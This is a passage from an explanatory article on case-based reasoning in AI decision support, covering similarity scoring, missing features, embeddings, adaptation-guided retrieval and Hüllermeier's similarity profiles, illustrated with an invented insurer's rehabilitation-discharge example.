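# Case-based reasoning and evidence sufficiency in AI decision support

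## What a recommendation from similar cases claims

Case-based reasoning is a way of solving a new problem by finding a similar past problem and reusing what people did about it. Lawyers who argue from precedent and mechanics who remember another car with the same rattle reason in much the same way. The method became a branch of artificial intelligence in the early 1980s, when Roger Schank's group at Yale University built the first programs that used it. Such programs have since given advice on aircraft repairs, medical diagnoses and faulty laser printers.

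Aamodt and Plaza's overview of the field, *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994), illustrates the idea with a physician who examines a patient, remembers another he treated two weeks earlier, and uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment to work out what to do now. In their example, the patients must resemble each other in important symptoms and not, say, in hair colour.

A case is a stored record of a past situation, what somebody decided or did about it, and often what followed. The case base is the collection of cases that a program searches, and the present case is the person, claim or situation that someone now has to make a decision about. Watson and Marir's 1994 review, *Case-Based Reasoning*, divides a typical case into a problem, a solution "and/or" an outcome, so a case may have no recorded outcome. A record of a problem and its solution is enough to propose something, but judging the proposal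 takes a record of how things turned out.

The program searches the case base with a similarity measure, a formula that scores how alike two cases are, usually from 0 to 1. It scores every stored case against the present one and keeps the k most similar, where k is a number the designer chooses. If k is 1, the program can copy what happened in the most similar case, and if k is 20, it can use what happened in most of the twenty. Unless the designer also sets a minimum score, a search with k = 20 returns twenty cases from any case base that has at least that many, even if none of them is much like the present case.

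### The four-step cycle

Aamodt and Plaza describe the whole process as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain.

Retrieval begins with what is expected to be a partial description of the present case. The program picks out the features to compare, finds a set of plausible matches and selects the best. If the description contains a feature that the program does not recognise, the program may disregard it or ask the user to explain it. This choice matters because a program that disregards the feature can lose the one unusual fact about a patient before the search begins.

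Reuse means carrying something over from the old case to the new one. In simple classification tasks, Aamodt and Plaza explain, the program treats the differences between the two cases as irrelevant and transfers the old answer unchanged. Watson and Marir give the example of a bank loan, where the applicant answers many questions and the result is only grant, reject or refer. Other programs adapt the old solution. *An Introduction to Case-Based Reasoning* (Kolodner, 1992) describes CHEF, a recipe planner that created a beef and broccoli dish from its recipe for chicken and snow peas. It deleted the boning step and lengthened the cooking time, because broccoli takes longer to cook than snow peas.

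In the revise step, someone tries the solution, and a person or a program repairs it if it fails. The trial usually happens outside the program because it requires a real oven or a real patient. Aamodt and Plaza note that in medicine the result may take from a few hours to several months to appear. The program can store the case in the meantime, but it has to mark the case as not yet evaluated. The retain step then adds the finished case to the case base, where the next search can find it.

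Few working systems carried out all four steps on their own. Adapting an old solution takes knowledge that designers often lacked. Leake (1996) reports in *CBR in Context* that many of them therefore dropped adaptation and built "retrieve and propose" systems, which leave the user to adapt and evaluate the retrieved solution. Kolodner had already advocated this division of labour in *Improving Human Decision Making through Case-Based Decision Aiding* (1991), with the machine storing and supplying cases and the person using them as guidelines to make the decision. Decision support of this kind leaves the user to carry out the revise step, which is the step most likely to catch a bad recommendation.

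### Why designers value it

The best-known early success of case-based reasoning was CLAVIER, a program for arranging aircraft parts in an oven. Lockheed, the US aerospace company, cured parts made of composite materials in a large autoclave, and the parts in each load changed how it heated and cooled. Nobody had a model of this effect, so the operators worked from drawings of layouts that had succeeded before, without being able to say why these had worked. CLAVIER, in regular use from autumn 1990, followed the operators' method of finding an old layout close to the parts now waiting and adapting it. According to Watson and Marir, its case base grew from 20 successful layouts to more than 150, and it came to retrieve or adapt a successful layout 90 percent of the time.

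The main attraction of case-based reasoning is that the designer can collect cases instead of working out a full theory of the domain. A rule-based program needs someone to state the rules, and in many fields nobody can. Leake observes that experts who resist attempts to distil their knowledge into rules are often eager to tell their "war stories". But the oven also suited this approach in other ways. The operators knew which parts they were loading, every load produced a result, and a bad layout meant discarding a part.

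Designers also value the method because it can show reasons for its advice. A rule-based program explains its advice by citing its rules, which the user may not understand or accept. A case-based program can show a real past case, which Leake counts as "compelling support" for its conclusions. British Airways ran a trial of a system called CaseLine, which held about 200 cases of past faults in the Boeing 747-400 and helped engineers find a repair while the aircraft was on the ground, perhaps for only an hour. The airline also saw a legal advantage. Watson and Marir suggest that if it were sued for negligence, it could show that its engineers had followed a procedure that had worked in an earlier case, which is simpler than proving a rule theoretically correct. But the engineers still had to treat the maintenance manuals as the final authority. They used the past case to decide where to look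 first, and had other grounds for declaring the aircraft fit to fly.

### The charge of anecdotal evidence

Critics have long objected that case-based reasoning is reasoning from anecdotes. As Voskoglou and Salem (2014) describe the objection in *Analogy-Based and Case-Based Reasoning*, the method generalises from a few past cases to the present one, and without statistically relevant data nothing guarantees that the generalisation is correct. They reply that all inductive reasoning from scarce data rests on anecdotes, so the fault is not peculiar to this method. They also argue that the criticism "has only a theoretical base", because the methods usually give satisfactory results in practice.

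The second reply is weak. Voskoglou and Salem offer it as their personal opinion, and even if results are satisfactory in most cases, some people will still get unsatisfactory ones. Another defence draws on medicine. Leake quotes a description of anecdotes as the "as-yet-unorganized evidence" at the forefront of the field. That is a good reason to collect and study anecdotes, but it gives little support for acting on one without further inquiry.

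Kolodner better explains why a trained doctor would use case-based reasoning, which she concedes can look like reasoning from hearsay. She argues that no training covers every combination of disorders, and that working out a rare combination from first principles takes a long time, so a doctor who has done it once saves effort by remembering the result. The doctor then treats that result as a hypothesis and judges whether the new patient has the same diseases, because the doctor "can't assume the old answer is correct".

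So Kolodner's defence treats past cases as a legitimate source of proposals only if somebody then validates each proposal against the new case. She knew that people often skip this step. She lists using old cases "blindly" among the pitfalls of the method, and she reports the criticism that people tend to accept an old answer as right without justifying it anew. Her remedy was to teach them to do better. Her answer to the critics no longer applies if nobody validates the proposal, or if the person who should validate it lacks the facts.

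### Similar, relevant, sufficient

Anyone who acts on a recommendation from past cases relies on three separate claims that would need to be validated and are easy to confuse.

One claim is that the past case is similar to the present one. Given a similarity measure, a computer can check this by arithmetic.

Another claim is that the past case is relevant, meaning that what the two cases have in common bears on the answer. Shared hair colour can raise a similarity score without helping a doctor decide. A past case can also be relevant without looking similar. Voskoglou and Salem recount an experiment by the psychologists Gick and Holyoak, who asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. Only 10 percent found the solution, which is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In a group that had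 first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending parts of his army down several roads at once, 30 percent found it, and 70 percent did when the experimenters told people to use the story. Judging relevance takes some understanding of why the old solution worked.

The remaining claim is that the evidence about the present case, together with the past cases and any rules that apply, is sufficient to justify the decision at the required standard. How much evidence is needed depends on what is at stake. Suggesting where to look for a fault in an aircraft requires less evidence than deciding to let it take off.

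A past case can be similar and relevant to a new one while the evidence is still insufficient for a decision. Suppose a doctor sees a child with a sore throat and a positive test for streptococcus. Last month he treated another child of the same age, with the same symptoms and test result, and penicillin cured her. The earlier case is similar, and it is relevant because the same bacterium was at work and the same drug acts on it. But nobody has asked whether the new patient is allergic to penicillin, so the doctor does not yet know enough to prescribe it. He cannot learn this from the earlier case and has to ask the parents.

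A case-based program may proceed without reporting such a gap. Kolodner lists coping with incomplete knowledge as a strength of the method, because the reasoner fills in what is missing with assumptions drawn from experience "and goes on from there". She adds that the answers will not always be right and that the reasoner must evaluate them carefully. This approach is sensible for a cook planning a dinner, but for the child with the sore throat it would mean assuming that there is no allergy because most children have none.

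### A patient in rehabilitation

The same gap can arise in decisions about money and care. In an invented example that resembles a disputed system in US health insurance, an insurer is paying for a woman's stay in a rehabilitation unit after a fracture. The insurer uses a system whose case base records each past patient's age, which bone they broke, how well they could walk on admission, whether they lived alone, and the day they went home. The system retrieves the 20 past patients most similar to her. Of these, 17 (85 percent) had gone home by day 17, so the system recommends ending her cover on day 17.

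Suppose the 20 patients really are similar to her, and also relevant, since age, injury and mobility affect how long people take to recover. Suppose too that pneumonia is going round the unit. The data the system reads has no entry on whether she has caught it, not even a negative test or a doctor's note that her lungs are clear. The system would therefore issue the same recommendation whether she was walking the corridor or lying in bed with a fever.

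Critics of anecdotal evidence could fairly object that 20 patients are too few. If 17,000 out of 20,000 similar patients had gone home by day 17, the figure of 85 percent would be far more reliable as a fact about patients like her, but the insurer would still know no more about her lungs. If she later turned out to be healthy, that wouldn't support the recommendation either, because the insurer had no way of knowing it when it set the date.

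Her recommendation can go wrong at four points, and a repair at one of them leaves the others as they were.

- The match. The similarity measure may omit a feature that matters or give too much weight to one that does not, so that the 20 patients are the wrong 20.
- The inference from their stays to hers. The records show when past patients left and may not show whether they were fit to leave. The retain step can make this worse: if a patient goes home on day 17 because her cover has ended, the system may store her as one more person who was home by day 17.
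- The display to a person. A case manager who sees "17 of 20 similar patients" next to a date has been given a concrete reason to agree, and no hint that anything is missing.
- The missing check. No step in the process asks whether the facts on file are enough to decide her case.

Such a check is an old idea. CREEK, one of the early systems that Aamodt and Plaza describe, stored an estimate of how much the absence of each case feature would affect the solution. This can work only for features that somebody thought to include. If the insurer's system had a required field for pneumonia, it could withhold its recommendation until a doctor or nurse had examined her.

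## How similar cases are found and what a match leaves out

A required field for pneumonia would also change which past patients the insurer's system finds. The designer decides which features to compare, how to score and weight each one, and how many cases to return, and each decision affects which patients the system treats as similar.

### Scoring and ranking

Once the designer has picked the features, each one needs a rule that scores how similar two values are. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Mechanisms for Case-Based Reasoning* (Cunningham, 2008) gives basic rules as distances, which become similarities when subtracted from 1. For a category such as diagnosis, the score is 1 if the two values are the same and 0 if they differ. For a number such as age, the program rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts the difference between them from 1. If the patients in the case base are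 between 50 and 100 years old, ages 80 and 85 are a tenth of the range apart and score 0.9.

Finer rules can score two different values as partly similar. Suppose the designer arranges diagnoses in a tree, with hip fracture and wrist fracture under "fracture", and "fracture" under "injury". A formula that Cunningham describes then gives the two fractures a similarity score of 0.5 instead of 0.

The program then combines the scores. The usual method, according to Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*, is a weighted average:

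similarity = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is a feature's score and w is its weight, or how much the feature counts. An expert or a user can set the weights, or a program can learn them from the data.

Suppose the woman in the rehabilitation unit is 80, has a hip fracture, and scores 4 out of 10 for walking ability. Age has weight 1, diagnosis 2 and walking ability 2. Past patient A was 85, had the same fracture and scored 5 for walking, which gives feature scores of 0.9, 1 and 0.9. Past patient B was 65, had the same fracture and scored 7 for walking, which gives 0.7, 1 and 0.7.

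- A: (1 × 0.9 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.9) / 5 = 0.94
- B: (1 × 0.7 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.7) / 5 = 0.82

If k is 1, the program returns A, who went home on day 17.

Now suppose a nurse finds that the woman has pneumonia, and the designer adds pneumonia as a feature with weight 3. B had pneumonia during his stay and A did not, so B scores 1 on the new feature and A scores 0.

- A: (4.7 + 3 × 0) / 8 = 0.59
- B: (4.1 + 3 × 1) / 8 = 0.89

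The ranking has reversed, although the facts about A and B have not changed. If B went home on day 30, the recommendation moves by almost two weeks.

The ranking can also change when the features and weights stay the same, because differences can be combined in several ways. Cunningham compares a point at (1, 1) with two others, at (5, 1) and (4, 4). Adding the differences gives distances of 4 and 6, and the straight-line distances are 4 and 4.24, so (5, 1) is nearer by both measures. A third formula, which gives even more influence to the largest difference, gives 4 and 3.78, so (4, 4) is nearer.

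A single total can also hide why a case ranks where it does. Bach and Mork (2020), in *On the Explanation of Similarity for Developing and Deploying CBR Systems*, searched the records of 768 women in a diabetes dataset and found two stored patients who scored 0.62 and 0.60 against the same query. One matched mostly on blood glucose, while the other matched less well on glucose and better on body mass index. A doctor who saw only the totals would think the two were nearly equal matches. Bach and Mork designed a bar chart for system developers that shows how much each feature contributes to the total. The chart covers only the features in the formula, so it would not have shown that A's 0.94 left out pneumonia.

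### When the features have no names

Hospitals and courts keep much of their information in free text, which is not divided into features, so many newer systems use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model produces from a piece of text. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The program compares two lists by their cosine similarity. It treats each list as an arrow in space, multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

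*Nyay-Darpan* (2025) describes a tool of this kind for consumer disputes in India. It assigns a new dispute to a sector, turns a summary of it into an embedding and ranks past judgments from the same sector by cosine similarity. It can also combine this with BM25, a standard formula for scoring shared words. The paper claims that the method "ensures contextual relevance", but cosine similarity measures only how close two texts are. A judgment can describe a very similar dispute that the court decided on a point missing from the new one.

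A clinical system in *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) finds past patients by cosine similarity, then uses their average cosine similarity as one of two measures of search quality. A search that picks the closest embeddings will tend to score well on that measure whether or not the patients are useful. The other measure, whether the retrieved cases agree on treatment, is a better test because it measures something outside the search formula.

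With embeddings, the designer does not have to list features, but also cannot adjust them individually. No single number in the embedding of a patient's notes stands for pneumonia, so nobody can give pneumonia a weight of 3. If the notes do not mention the patient's lungs, the model still produces a full set of numbers, with no blank to show that the information is missing.

In *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, Zelina, Řeháček and colleagues (2026) compared the records of 4,267 Czech breast-cancer patients. Two patients may have similar social histories but completely different treatment, so a general similarity score has no clear meaning. The researchers worked with oncologists to divide similarity into ten categories, such as medication, family history and side effects. For each category, their program used the headings in the notes to select the relevant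 paragraphs, then compared patients on those alone.

To test the scores, three clinicians rated how similar five other patients were to each of ten chosen patients in every category. The best versions of the program reached an average rank correlation of 0.31 with the clinicians' ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, that is roughly equivalent to ordering two out of every three pairs of patients as the clinicians did. The correlation was above 0.6 in some categories and near zero in others. The clinicians disagreed with each other about social history, allergies and side effects, so the results for those categories are unreliable. Dividing the notes by category recovers some of the information lost in the embedding, since a doctor who cares about treatment can search on treatment alone.

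### What a high score can hide

A's score of 0.94 before the nurse examined the woman was calculated correctly, but it measured agreement only on age, diagnosis and walking ability, so even a score of 1 would have been no safer.

A program can catch an unrecorded feature by testing the match after the search. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe "validated retrieval", a method by Simoudis and Miller in which each stored case comes with a set of tests and their results. The program first finds cases by surface similarity. It then applies each case's tests to the present problem and keeps the case only if every result agrees. If A's record included a clear chest X-ray, the insurer could not use A as a guide until the woman had an X-ray too. This protects her only if someone chose to record the X-ray when A went home.

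Another difficulty is that a feature may exist but have a blank entry. Bogaerts and Leake point out in *Facilitating CBR for Incompletely-Described Cases* that it may be impractical or impossible to find every relevant feature of a new problem before the search. To handle a blank, the program can leave the feature out, count the blank as a perfect match, or fill in the average for the case base.

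Suppose the woman's entry for pneumonia is blank, and 5 percent of the stored patients had pneumonia. The feature is coded 0 for no pneumonia and 1 for pneumonia, so filling in the average gives her a value of 0.05. On this feature she then scores 0.95 with A and 0.05 with B. The table shows the totals for each way of handling the blank, and what they would be if somebody examined her.

| Her entry for pneumonia | Similarity to A (no pneumonia) | Similarity to B (pneumonia) |
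|---|---|---|
| Blank, left out of the sum | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Blank, counted as a match | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Blank, filled with the average | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Examined, has pneumonia | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Examined, does not have it | 0.96 | 0.51 |

All three ways of handling the missing value rank A first. Filling in the average does so by the widest margin, because most patients do not have pneumonia and the program therefore treats her almost as if she didn't either. But the last two rows show that the order depends on whether she has pneumonia, which nobody has established.

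A program can use this kind of calculation to decide what to ask. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues report that McSherry built a product-recommendation system that ends its dialogue with the user only when no further answer could bring up a more similar case. Under that rule, the insurer's system could not settle on A, because one possible answer about her lungs would put B ahead.

Weights lead to poor matches when they reflect which features were easy to collect. An insurer has age and diagnosis on every bill, but someone who has watched the patient walk must report walking ability. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues note that a feature's availability has no bearing on whether it predicts a case's relevance. Convenient features can also overlap. If the designer adds "retired" and "receives a pension" with weight 1 each, the program comes close to counting age three times, even though each weight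 looks reasonable on its own.

Learning the weights from data can correct some of this. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* describes a method that predicts each stored case from all the others and looks for the weights that make the errors smallest. If "retired" adds nothing to the prediction, its weight can fall. But the method can weigh only the columns in the data. It also treats errors of the same size as equally bad unless the designer specifies otherwise, even though sending a sick woman home a week early is worse than keeping a healthy one a week too long. In experiments summarised by Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues, Wilke and Bergmann found that weights chosen to reduce the cost of decisions led to lower costs than weights chosen for accuracy.

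If a search must return k cases and none is close, it will return poor matches however good its features and weights are. The formal definition of retrieval in *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) sets no minimum similarity, which is typical. With k set to 20, a system that followed this definition would return 20 cases even for a patient with a rare bone disease who resembles nobody in the case base.

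Some programs give closer cases a larger vote, but this only weights the retrieved cases relative to each other and does not show whether any of them is close to the present case. In the scheme that Cunningham describes, each case's vote is 1 divided by its distance from the present case. Suppose 17 of 20 retrieved patients went home by day 17, and all 20 are equally far away. The weighted share is 85 percent whether that distance is 0.1 or 0.8, because the distance cancels out. A minimum similarity would reject the distant cases, provided the designer could say where to set it.

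Fixing the number of retrieved cases, k, also affects how researchers measure success. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a legal search task in which a system receives a Canadian Federal Court decision with its citations removed and must find the earlier cases the court cited. The system must name exactly five cases for each of 400 decisions. If the court cited only two of the available cases, at least three of the five answers are wrong.

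### Cases whose solutions can be made to fit

The methods described so far look for the most similar case. Barry Smyth and Mark Keane, two computer scientists in Dublin, argued that this is often the wrong aim, because the user needs a case whose solution will work after some changes, and the most similar case may be hard or impossible to adapt. Their alternative, adaptation-guided retrieval, ranks past cases by how easily the program could adapt their solutions.

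Smyth and Keane's system, Déjà Vu, designed software to control vehicles that carry coils of steel around a mill. Their paper *Retrieving Reusable Design Cases* gives an example in which the new task is to move a buggy forward to a machine called a tension-reel at two speeds, fast at first and then slow before it stops. One stored program moves the buggy forward to the tension-reel at a single speed. Another raises a lifting platform at two speeds. The buggy program matches the new task on four of the five features and the platform program on one, so with equal weights they would score 0.8 and 0.2.

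The platform program is nevertheless the better starting point. Déjà Vu can turn it into the new program with simple substitutions for the vehicle, the direction and the destination, whereas changing from one speed to two means adding new steps. The similarity score counts each mismatch regardless of how much work it would take to remove.

Déjà Vu searches for old cases it can adapt to the new task, using a set of "specialists" that each describe one kind of change and how to make it. The program pairs a feature of an old case with a feature of the new task only if some specialist can turn one into the other, and it drops any case that leaves part of the new task unpaired. As part of the search, it then estimates how much work the specialists would have to do on each remaining case.

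The program also checks whether one change would conflict with another part of the design. A faster vehicle, for example, uses more power and may run out before it arrives. The program has ten general strategies for repairing such conflicts. It adds the likely repairs to its estimate and chooses the case that needs the least change overall.

Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Experiments on adaptation-guided retrieval in case-based design*, compared adaptation-guided retrieval with a standard similarity measure. In one trial, with 45 stored cases and 45 new problems all from the same plant layout, adaptation-guided retrieval found the most adaptable case every time, and the similarity measure found it 70 percent of the time. They then ran 45 problems against 120 stored cases from eight plant layouts. Adaptation-guided retrieval was again right every time, but the similarity measure was right only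 12 percent of the time. It favoured cases from the same plant as the new problem because they mentioned the very same machines, although cases from other plants were often easier to adapt.

Smyth and Keane also timed the whole process, including adaptation, on 45 problems with 100 stored cases. Solutions took an average of 2.07 seconds with adaptation-guided retrieval and 6.22 seconds with similarity-based retrieval. They give the totals as 120 and 280 seconds, but 45 problems at 2.07 seconds come to only about 93. By either set of figures, adaptation-guided retrieval saved more time than its extra search work took.

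The perfect accuracy is less impressive than it looks because Smyth and Keane scored both methods on finding the most adaptable case, which one of them was built to do. They admit that a more elaborate set of weights would improve the similarity measure, but add that this would indirectly add the same knowledge about adaptation. The drop from 70 to 12 percent is more useful because it shows how badly a plausible similarity measure can do on a larger and more varied case base, even when every feature is recorded.

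The same idea applies to the rehabilitation unit. A doctor may know roughly how much longer a weak walker stays than a strong one, but have no rule for adjusting the length of a stay for pneumonia. B is then the better guide for a patient known to have pneumonia, and the doctor can conclude this without choosing a weight. But someone has to supply the knowledge about adjustments, and a system that copies the old discharge date unchanged has no such knowledge.

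### Language models and surface matching

The similarity measure in Smyth and Keane's larger trial went wrong because it rewarded shared names. Relying on shared wording causes the same problem in legal search. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* explains that the cases a court cites are often related to its decision by their legal function, not by shared wording alone. The paper's system runs both a word search and an embedding search, takes up to 1,000 candidates from each, and reranks them using 34 features of each query-candidate pair.

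*ReaKase-8B* (2025) uses a language model to extract the key elements of a case and the relations between them, and to write out the legal reasoning. The system builds the case's embedding from this material, so two cases that apply the same reasoning to different facts are more likely to have similar embeddings.

Combining word search with embeddings helps when two people describe the same thing in different terms. It is harder to show that this combination matches cases on more than surface features. *Springdrift* (2026) tested a combined search over an AI agent's stored experiences with 200 queries, and it did better than embeddings alone. But the test judged a case's relevance partly by the keywords it shared with the query. The paper warns that this favours the word search, and that a realistic test would need people to judge relevance.

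Better evidence comes from a test in which the needed documents do not resemble the question. *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether water that drains from potted plants can safely be reused on them. The document that answers this explains why the runoff is harmful, and a search for similar text tends to rank it low. On BRIGHT, a collection of such questions, keyword search scored 14.5 out of 100 on a measure that is higher when the needed documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

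Kim and colleagues had a language model write a plan for answering the question and rank the documents by how well they served the plan. Guided by the plan's most important step, the program also fetched documents similar to the best ones found so far. This raised the score to 24.7. The score reached 28.3 with a model trained on reasoning problems, although they caution that such training data may overlap with the test.

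Reasoning about what the question needs corrects some of the errors of surface matching. The improvement is large, but a score of 28.3 still leaves many needed documents far down the list or missing from it. Kim and colleagues explain that ranking alone cannot fix this, because a model that reorders the first 100 results cannot recover a document that the original search left out. The figures also measure retrieval of documents rather than past cases with outcomes, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the method would find a comparable patient.

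Language models can also compare two cases directly. *EXAR*, by Bergmann, Brand and colleagues, reviews systems in which the model writes a feature-by-feature comparison of a stored case and a new one. The comparison lists named features that an embedding hides, so a doctor could check it for pneumonia. The review also reports continuing problems with consistency and control, so the doctor could not assume that every comparison will mention pneumonia.

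The model may also take over adaptation. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a design in which the model selects useful parts of old solutions, alters them to suit the new problem and combines them. Developers then no longer need to write specialists by hand, which was a large part of the work of building a system like Déjà Vu. But this also removes a safeguard, because Déjà Vu rejected a case when it had no specialist for one of the differences, whereas a language model has no such list and can write a fluent adaptation of almost any case.

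*MED-COPILOT* (2026) adds the cases of similar past patients to a medical assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search puts documents or past cases in a language model's input before the model answers. The assistant also uses clinical guidelines, which can help when a patient has a condition that the similar patients did not have.

Such an assistant still depends on what it receives about the present patient. In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI*, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue that the debate about errors has focused on statements that models invent and should turn to patient data that the search fails to find. If a nurse has written in the woman's notes that her breathing sounds wrong and the search misses that line, the model will compare her with past patients without that information.

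## When similar past cases support a conclusion about a new one

Suppose the search reads every line of the woman's notes and finds the right past patients. Case-based reasoning then predicts the length of her stay from theirs by assuming that similar problems have similar solutions. This similarity assumption is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't specify how similar the solutions will be. It also doesn't help when two patients who resemble her equally stayed for very different lengths of time.

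### The similarity profile

Hüllermeier, in *Credible Case-Based Inference Using Similarity Profiles*, gives the assumption an exact form. He begins with a strict reading, in which two solutions are always at least as similar as the two problems. Real applications usually break this rule, so he replaces it with a function that he calls the similarity profile. For each degree of similarity between problems, the profile gives the lowest similarity between their solutions:

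ζ(a) = the lowest similarity between the solutions of x and y, over all pairs of problems x and y whose similarity is a

The pairs include problems that haven't come up yet. If ζ(0.94) is 0.85, then any two patients, past or future, with a similarity of 0.94 have stays with a similarity of at least 0.85.

The insurer also needs to score the similarity of two stays. It divides their difference in days by 100 and subtracts the result from 1, setting any negative score to 0. Stays of 17 and 32 days differ by 15 days, so their similarity is 0.85.

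Each past patient limits how long the woman's stay can be. Patient A had a similarity score of 0.94 with her and stayed 17 days. The profile value at 0.94 is 0.85, so her stay can differ from his by at most 15 days and must last between 2 and 32 days. Patient C had a similarity score of 0.80 with her and stayed 40 days. If the profile value at 0.80 is 0.75, her stay can differ from C's by at most 25 days and must last between 15 and 65 days. Both limits apply, so her stay must fall in the overlap, from 15 to 32 days, which Hüllermeier calls the credible set.

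A system that copies the most similar case would answer "17 days". The same evidence, used carefully, allows 17 days but also 30. It can also indicate a stay of 25 days, which neither patient had. Although C is the poorer match, his case raises the lower limit from 2 days to 15.

The answer depends heavily on the profile. Under the strict reading, A would allow 11 to 23 days and C would allow 20 to 60, leaving only 20 to 23. If C had stayed 50 days, his range would have been 30 to 70, which would not overlap with A's. An empty credible set is certain to be wrong, so the designer can conclude that the assumed profile is too high.

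A feature missing from the records can also lower the profile. Suppose two patients have a similarity score of 0.94 but stayed 17 and 60 days because one had pneumonia, which the system does not record. Their stays differ by 43 days, so the profile at 0.94 can be no higher than 0.57. A then allows any stay up to 60 days, and the credible set widens to 15–60 days. The insurer gets a vaguer answer, which is appropriate when it does not know whether the woman has pneumonia.

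In the extreme case, two patients with a given degree of similarity had stays 100 days apart. The profile at that degree is zero, so the stays only have to be at least 0 similar, and every possible stay meets that requirement. A past patient with that degree of similarity to the woman therefore rules nothing out. If the profile is zero at every degree of similarity, even a thousand past patients rule nothing out. Hüllermeier expects this to be rare in practice, but a designer has to check for it.

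### Estimating the profile from stored cases

Nobody knows the true profile, so the program estimates it from the case base. It divides the scale of problem similarity into bands, such as 0.9 to 1, and compares every pair of stored cases. For each band, it records the lowest solution similarity among the pairs in that band.

This estimate is usually too optimistic, because the lowest value in a sample cannot be below the lowest value overall and will often be above it. Within a band, the most different stays may differ by 15 days in the case base but by 43 days among patients outside it. If pneumonia reached the unit only last week, the case base may contain no pair of patients that shows its effect. New cases can lower the estimate but never raise it. The estimate is most optimistic for a band with no pairs, which Hüllermeier's method gives a value of 1, as if problems that similar always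 had identical solutions. A cautious designer could enter 0 instead, which can only widen the credible set.

Hüllermeier proves that the estimate nevertheless improves as cases accumulate, falling towards the highest profile that is still valid for those bands. He also shows that, with m bands and n stored cases, the probability that the credible set misses the true solution is at most 2m / (n + 1).

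The proof uses a symmetry argument. In each band, one pair of cases sets the lowest value, so at most 2m cases determine the whole estimate. A new case can fall outside the credible set only if adding it would lower the estimate, which would make it one of those 2m. If all n + 1 cases come from the same source in random order, each is equally likely to have arrived last, so the chance that the newest case is one of the 2m is at most 2m/(n + 1). Conformal prediction, a common way to put ranges around predictions, uses a similar argument.

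With 10 bands and 20 stored cases, the limit on the error is 95 percent, which is useless. With 399 stored cases, it is 5 percent. These counts include every case the program used to estimate the profile, even if it then takes limits only from the 20 most similar. The true error can be much lower than the limit. In a simulation with 25 cases and 5 bands, the limit is 38 percent, but Hüllermeier found an error rate of a little over 10 percent across 1,000 runs.

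The theorem holds for any similarity measure. One based on hair colour would produce a low profile and therefore wide ranges, so the user would see that the matches were of little use. The width varied greatly in Hüllermeier's tests on public datasets. On a dataset of 209 computer processors, the ranges covered 7 percent of the outcome scale on average and contained the true value 98 percent of the time. On 277 breast-tumour cases, they contained the true value 99 percent of the time but covered 88 percent of the scale, which made them almost uninformative. A single unusual pair can widen every range, so he also tried ignoring the most extreme 4 percent of pairs in each band. This cut the average width for the tumour cases to 40 percent of the scale, but the ranges then contained the true value only 73 percent of the time.

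The guarantee requires cases drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. An infection that spreads from bed to bed breaks the independence, and a new admissions policy changes the distribution. Even when both conditions hold, an error rate of 5 percent is an average over all the patients who might arrive. The rate could be much higher among those with pneumonia, and the guarantee doesn't determine which group's rate should apply to the woman.

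### Testing a case base for regularity

A designer can test before deployment whether similar cases in a case base tend to have similar solutions. Premraj and Shepperd, in *Assessing Case Base Quality*, did this for programs that estimate how much work a software project will take. Of 20 earlier studies in that field that compared case-based prediction with regression, nine favoured the case-based method, seven favoured regression and four were inconclusive. Premraj and Shepperd suspected that some of the case bases caused these inconsistent results.

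One study applied Mantel's randomisation test to records of 77 projects collected by a Canadian software house. For every pair of projects, the test measures how far apart they are in their features and in the effort they took. It calculates the correlation between these two sets of distances, then shuffles one set thousands of times and recalculates the correlation each time. If the shuffled distances correlate as strongly as the real ones, similar features are no guide to similar effort.

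Premraj and Shepperd ran the test on 30 random samples of 51 projects. In every sample, the real correlation was higher than all 4,999 shuffled ones, so the case base had some regularity. But the correlations were only between 0.15 and 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. A designer who looked only at statistical significance would have approved this case base without noticing how poor many of its matches were. In one sample, project 10 was the tenth closest of 50 to project 1 in features but the 48th closest in effort, while project 4 was 48th in features and seventh in effort.

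Some past projects were much more useful for estimating effort than others. Premraj and Shepperd scored each one by how well its distance from other projects predicted the difference in effort, and the scores in one sample ranged from −0.09 to 0.71. They then had the program skip projects with low scores and use the next nearest one. Moderate filtering reduced the total error, but strict filtering increased it again because the program skipped too many similar projects and used distant ones instead. They chose the best setting using the same results they report, and they used only one dataset, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

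The insurer could run the same test on past stays to find out whether its recorded features predict them. But the test treats every recorded stay as the right answer, as Hüllermeier's theorem does.

### When a past decision stands in for the right answer

A patient's discharge date depends partly on her recovery and partly on other people's decisions. If a case base stores only that date, its users cannot tell how much each contributed.

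Payment rules can matter a lot when judging whether past cases are similar enough to a new one. Medicare Advantage is a privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. *First-dollar cost-sharing for skilled nursing facility care in medicare advantage plans* examines seven Medicare Advantage plans that introduced a charge of $25 to $150 for each day in a nursing facility. In those plans, annual nursing-facility days per 100 hospitalised members fell from 768 to 751, while in seven comparable plans without the new charge they rose from 722 to 808. After adjustment, the charge was associated with 87 fewer days per 100 hospitalised members.

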